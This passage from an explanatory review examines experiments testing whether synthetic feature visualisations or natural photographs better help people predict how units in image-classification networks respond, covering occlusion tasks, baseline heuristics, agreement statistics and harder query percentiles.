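The blurred condition gives viewers a strong hint by pointing to the part of each photograph that matters most, so it could plausibly have helped them more than the plain photographs did.

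Each person answered 18 real trials, one per unit, and three easy catch trials. The researchers made ten sets of images, and five people in each condition answered each set, giving 900 real answers per condition across 180 different pairs of patched photographs. The first two authors also did every trial in every condition to estimate how well a fully informed and motivated person could do.

### What participants scored

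| Reference images | Correct answers of crowd workers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural, mixed or blurred | 66–67%, depending on the condition |

(The ± figures are two standard errors. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, and its main text 67%.)

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. The photographs' lead had disappeared. The fifth explanation predicts this, and the second predicts it for the part of the lead that comes from context. The margins of error are wide enough that photographs or visualisations could still have led by five or six points, but a lead as large as the one in the second laboratory experiment would have shown up clearly.

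The synthetic images made people a little better at telling which part of a picture mattered, but again no better than ordinary photographs did. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that optimised images give viewers a better grasp of causes. If photographs had misled people into thinking that a wheel unit responds to whole cars, people who had seen them should have scored lower than those who had seen synthetic images, but they did not.

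Mixing the two kinds of image added nothing. People in the mixed group saw fewer images of each kind, which might have hidden a small benefit from combining them. But if each kind supplied something important that the other lacked, four or five of each should have been enough to show it.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that blurring everything in a photograph except the part that excites the unit did not help people. It should have helped if people struggle with photographs because they can't tell which part matters. The blur may have removed useful context along with the distractions. Or people may have known roughly what to look for in all the conditions, but had trouble judging the two patched copies.

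Geirhos and colleagues cite this study, together with the laboratory experiments, as evidence that photographs help people more. The occlusion scores don't support this conclusion. If synthetic images were less informative about photographs because the network processes them differently, people should have done worse with them in this task too.

### Did the crowd workers try?

Inattention is unlikely to explain why scores were similar in several conditions. To be included, participants had to pass a block of four practice trials without a mistake, get at least two of the three catch trials right and spend a plausible amount of time on the task. They took about four to nine seconds per trial, and longer when they had references to look at. The two authors, who understood the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

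The researchers also repeated the standard task on the same online platform, with 260 people and nine of the original units. People scored 84 ± 3% with photographs and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images, so crowd workers' scores can differ greatly between the two kinds of image when the task allows it. The table compares the two tasks.

| | Photographs | Synthetic images | Lead of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
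| Standard task, online | 84% | 65% | 19 points |
| Occlusion task, online | 66–67% | 67% | none |

People scored almost the same with synthetic images in both tasks, but the images helped less in the occlusion task, where people scored 60% without any references, compared with close to 50% in the standard task. After correction for these baselines, people got the answer from synthetic images in 30% of trials in the standard task and about 18% in the occlusion task. For photographs, the figure fell from 68% to between 15% and 18%.

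Changing the task made both feature visualisations and photographs less useful, but it affected photographs far more. Preventing scene matching doesn't account for all of this loss, because the occlusion task also left out the weakly activating references. But leaving them out can't explain why photographs lost their lead, because photographs still led without those references in the second laboratory experiment.

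The group that saw no references did not have to pass the practice trials, because those trials have no obvious right answer without references. The other groups were therefore better trained and more strictly selected, which could account for some of their seven-point advantage. This doesn't affect the comparison between photographs and synthetic images, since both of those groups faced the same requirements.

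### What simple rules can achieve

People without references did better than chance because a photograph contains clues about where a network is likely to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four rules that a participant might follow without knowing anything about the unit:

- Keep the centre visible, by choosing the copy with the patch further from the middle.
- Keep the main object visible. Three of the researchers looked at every trial and judged which patch covered more of it.
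- Keep the detailed part visible, by choosing the copy whose patch covers the pixels with less variation, such as a stretch of blue sky.
- Keep the eye-catching part visible, according to a model that predicts where people look.

The rules about the main object and about detail scored highest, at 63% each. This is slightly better than people managed without references and only about four points below the scores with references.

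The score for the main object depends on how the three researchers' judgements are combined. In 58 of the 180 trials, they found no clear main object or disagreed about it, and the calculation replaced unclear judgements with random choices. Averaging their individual scores gives 63%, but taking the majority of their votes gives 70%, which is higher than the crowd scored with any kind of reference. So three people who ignored the unit and voted on the main object in each picture would have done at least as well as a typical participant who had studied nine images of what excites the unit.

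This raises doubts about what the references taught people. Someone who sees nine photographs of animals may conclude that the unit responds to animals, and then choose whichever copy shows the animal more clearly. Their score will rise, but they will mostly have learned to apply the object rule. The same could happen with synthetic images that show recognisable parts of objects. The experiment can't distinguish this from real knowledge of the unit, because both usually lead to the same choice.

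### How far participants agreed with each other

Two groups can have the same score and reach it in different ways. To look for such differences, the researchers compared the choices of pairs of people who had judged the same images. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of trials in which two people agree, $p_o$, for the share $p_e$ in which they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

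A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people would agree on half of the trials by chance but actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4.

Average agreement between people was at most about 0.4, so they partly relied on the same information but often made different choices. Their choices matched the eye-catching rule more closely than the centre rule or the detail rule. People who had seen unmodified photographs, either alone or in the mixed condition, agreed with each other more than people who had seen only synthetic images.

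Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people tend to pick out the same things in natural images because they have a lifetime of practice with them. Synthetic images are unfamiliar and leave more room for interpretation, so one person may notice a texture where another sees a shape.

This fits the first explanation, because it suggests that synthetic images are harder to read consistently. But people who had seen photographs agreed more often without being more accurate, so they must also have agreed more often on wrong answers. The photographs apparently gave them a clearer idea of what to look for, but not necessarily a more accurate one. For example, photographs of birds in trees might lead everyone to keep the bird visible when the unit responds to the branches. The researchers did not vary how familiar the images were, so the familiarity hypothesis remains untested.

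### Equal information or an insensitive test

Equal scores could mean that photographs and synthetic images help people equally in judging which part of a picture matters, or that the test is not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

One reason to doubt the test is that the patch always has the same size and shape, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge limits how precisely it can cover the decisive part. If the dog's face fills most of the photograph, for example, a patch that covers 16% of the picture will hide the eye and much of the face around it. A participant who thinks the unit responds to faces will then choose the same copy as one who knows it responds to eyes. The test can show whether people know roughly where to look, but often not whether they can make the fine distinction the method is best known for.

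Many trials may also have been hard for anyone, because the two copies activated the unit almost equally. The researchers measured this with the relative difference

$$\Delta=\frac{a_u(x_{p_{\text{spare}}})-a_u(x_{p_{\text{hide}}})}{a_u(x)}$$

where $x$ is the uncovered photograph. If the photograph gives an activation of 10 and the two copies give 9 and 3, the difference is 0.6. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole picture, covering any one part changes little, and the difference might be 0.1. The differences varied widely even though all the photographs activated their units very strongly. People tended to do better when the difference was larger, particularly for the units in the pooling branches.

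Scores also depended much more on the unit than on the kind of reference. One unit in the eighth module, which seemed to respond to yellow and black, was easy in all conditions. For most units people did only a little better than guessing, and for one in the second module they did clearly worse than guessing. The researchers could not tell what that unit responded to from either the references or the queries. With only 18 units, a few like this can hide a difference between kinds of reference that exists in the others.

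The high baseline leaves little room for improvement as well, and the two authors' scores suggest that the practical limit is far below 100%.

A rough calculation helps to judge how much this matters. Suppose that a correct answer in the standard task reflected knowledge of the decisive feature, and that such knowledge is equally useful in the occlusion task whichever images it came from. In the online version of the standard task, photographs gave people the answer in 68% of trials and synthetic images in 30%. In the occlusion task, synthetic images raised scores by 7 points. Photographs should then have raised them by

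$$7\times\frac{68}{30}\approx 16\text{ points}$$

They raised them by 6 or 7. By this calculation, knowledge of the decisive part made up less than half of what people seemed to have learned from photographs in the standard task. The rest would have come from matching scenes or ruling out the wrong query.

The gain from synthetic images is uncertain by about five points, though. If the true gain was only 3 points, the expected gain from photographs would be 7, which is what people achieved, and the equal scores would not be evidence of shortcuts. So the results favour the fifth explanation and the role of context, but they don't establish how large either effect is.

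The MACO experiment by Fel and colleagues showed that occlusion tasks can detect differences between kinds of image. But it used output classes and a different rule for placing the second patch, so the task may be less sensitive with inner units and the standard patches.

Asking people to point, as Colin and colleagues did in their localisation task, avoids the need for fixed patches. The score then depends on the heatmap used as the answer key, so the team rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second, independent method. The networks ranked in broadly the same order. Giving one group photographs and another synthetic images in this task would be a finer test of the claim about causes.

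Klein and Brendel also changed the task in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, asking participants to match five sets of photographs to feature visualisations. They wanted to find an upper bound on how much the visualisations can explain. A set of photographs shows more of what a unit responds to than a single query does, so one odd picture matters less. As the title indicates, they were not convinced that the visualisations explain hidden units well enough, even at this upper bound.

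### Less extreme photographs

The occlusion task changes what people have to find in a photograph but still uses photographs that activate the unit very strongly. In their study of nine networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel instead kept the standard task, with two different photographs as queries, and chose less extreme queries. People still learned about the unit from the same references, its most extreme images.

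They did this for ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50. The strongly activating query came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one from the corresponding 1st, 5th or 15th. The last two columns of the table are calculated, the first from the size of ImageNet's training set (about 1.28 million photographs) and the second by assuming that the activations follow a bell curve.

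| Difficulty | Strongly activating query | Photographs that activate the unit more | Distance between the two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ranks 181 to 200 | about 190 | 7.2 standard deviations |
| Medium | 99th percentile | about 13,000 | 4.7 standard deviations |
| Hard | 95th percentile | about 64,000 | 3.3 standard deviations |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | about 190,000 | 2.1 standard deviations |

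With photographs as references, people's scores dropped sharply from the easy to the medium level, and fell further as the queries became less extreme. For ResNet-50, people scored about 83% at the easy level. The paper shows the scores for the harder levels only in a bar chart, without exact values.

The researchers tested synthetic images only on ResNet-50 and at only one harder level, because the scores had been fairly low to begin with. At that level, people scored close to 50%, so the synthetic images were almost useless. This level is medium in the text but "hard" in the chart's legend, so it is unclear whether the scores fell this far at the 99th percentile or at the 95th.

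Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel describe the step from easy to medium as a small change. It is small in percentiles, but medium queries rank thousands of places below the references, whereas easy queries come directly after them. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of others do, so someone who can't choose correctly at this level has learned little about how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

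Most of the explanations predict such a drop. A query further down the ranking resembles the reference photographs less, so people should do less well by matching scenes. It may also contain a weaker or different form of the feature, which neither kind of reference shows. The argument from extremes, described under the third explanation, applies to photographs as well as synthetic images, since both kinds of reference come from far outside the range of the harder queries.

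The change in the gap between the two kinds of image would be more informative, but it is hard to interpret. Scores with photographs started further above 50%, so they could fall by more points for that reason alone. Scene matching was also still possible in the experiment, so it could explain any lead that photographs kept.

### Whether the harder questions were fair

A unit might respond very strongly to one kind of thing and moderately to another, in which case people doing the harder task would learn about the first kind and be tested on the second. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered this objection and argued that the distribution of such a unit's activations should have separate peaks, with a distinct group of photographs at the top. They plotted the distributions for 15 randomly chosen units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they concluded that the harder queries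 probably involved the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

This only partly answers the objection. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder questions concerned two versions of ResNet-50. A unit can also respond to several kinds of object and still have a smooth activation curve. Suppose cats excite a unit strongly and cars about 70% as strongly, as in the example under the fourth explanation. Activations will vary within each group, since some cats and cars are small, partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle. The two groups will overlap and can form one smooth curve, with mostly cats at the very top and many cars a little further down. People who had studied nine images of cats would then have to guess how the unit responds to cars.

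If this happened often, polysemantic units would account for part of the fall in scores. Comparing the photographs at each level would help to check this, because a change of subject, such as from cats to cars, should be visible even if the curve is smooth.

Because of a sampling mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at all levels of difficulty. The decline was just as clear in these 63 alone, so the change in units can't explain it.

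For almost every unit, people did best at the easy level and worst at the hard one. The size of the drop had little to do with their easy-level scores, and some units with excellent scores became very difficult. Researchers who use the standard task to find the units people understand best may therefore choose some whose behaviour people can predict only at the extremes.
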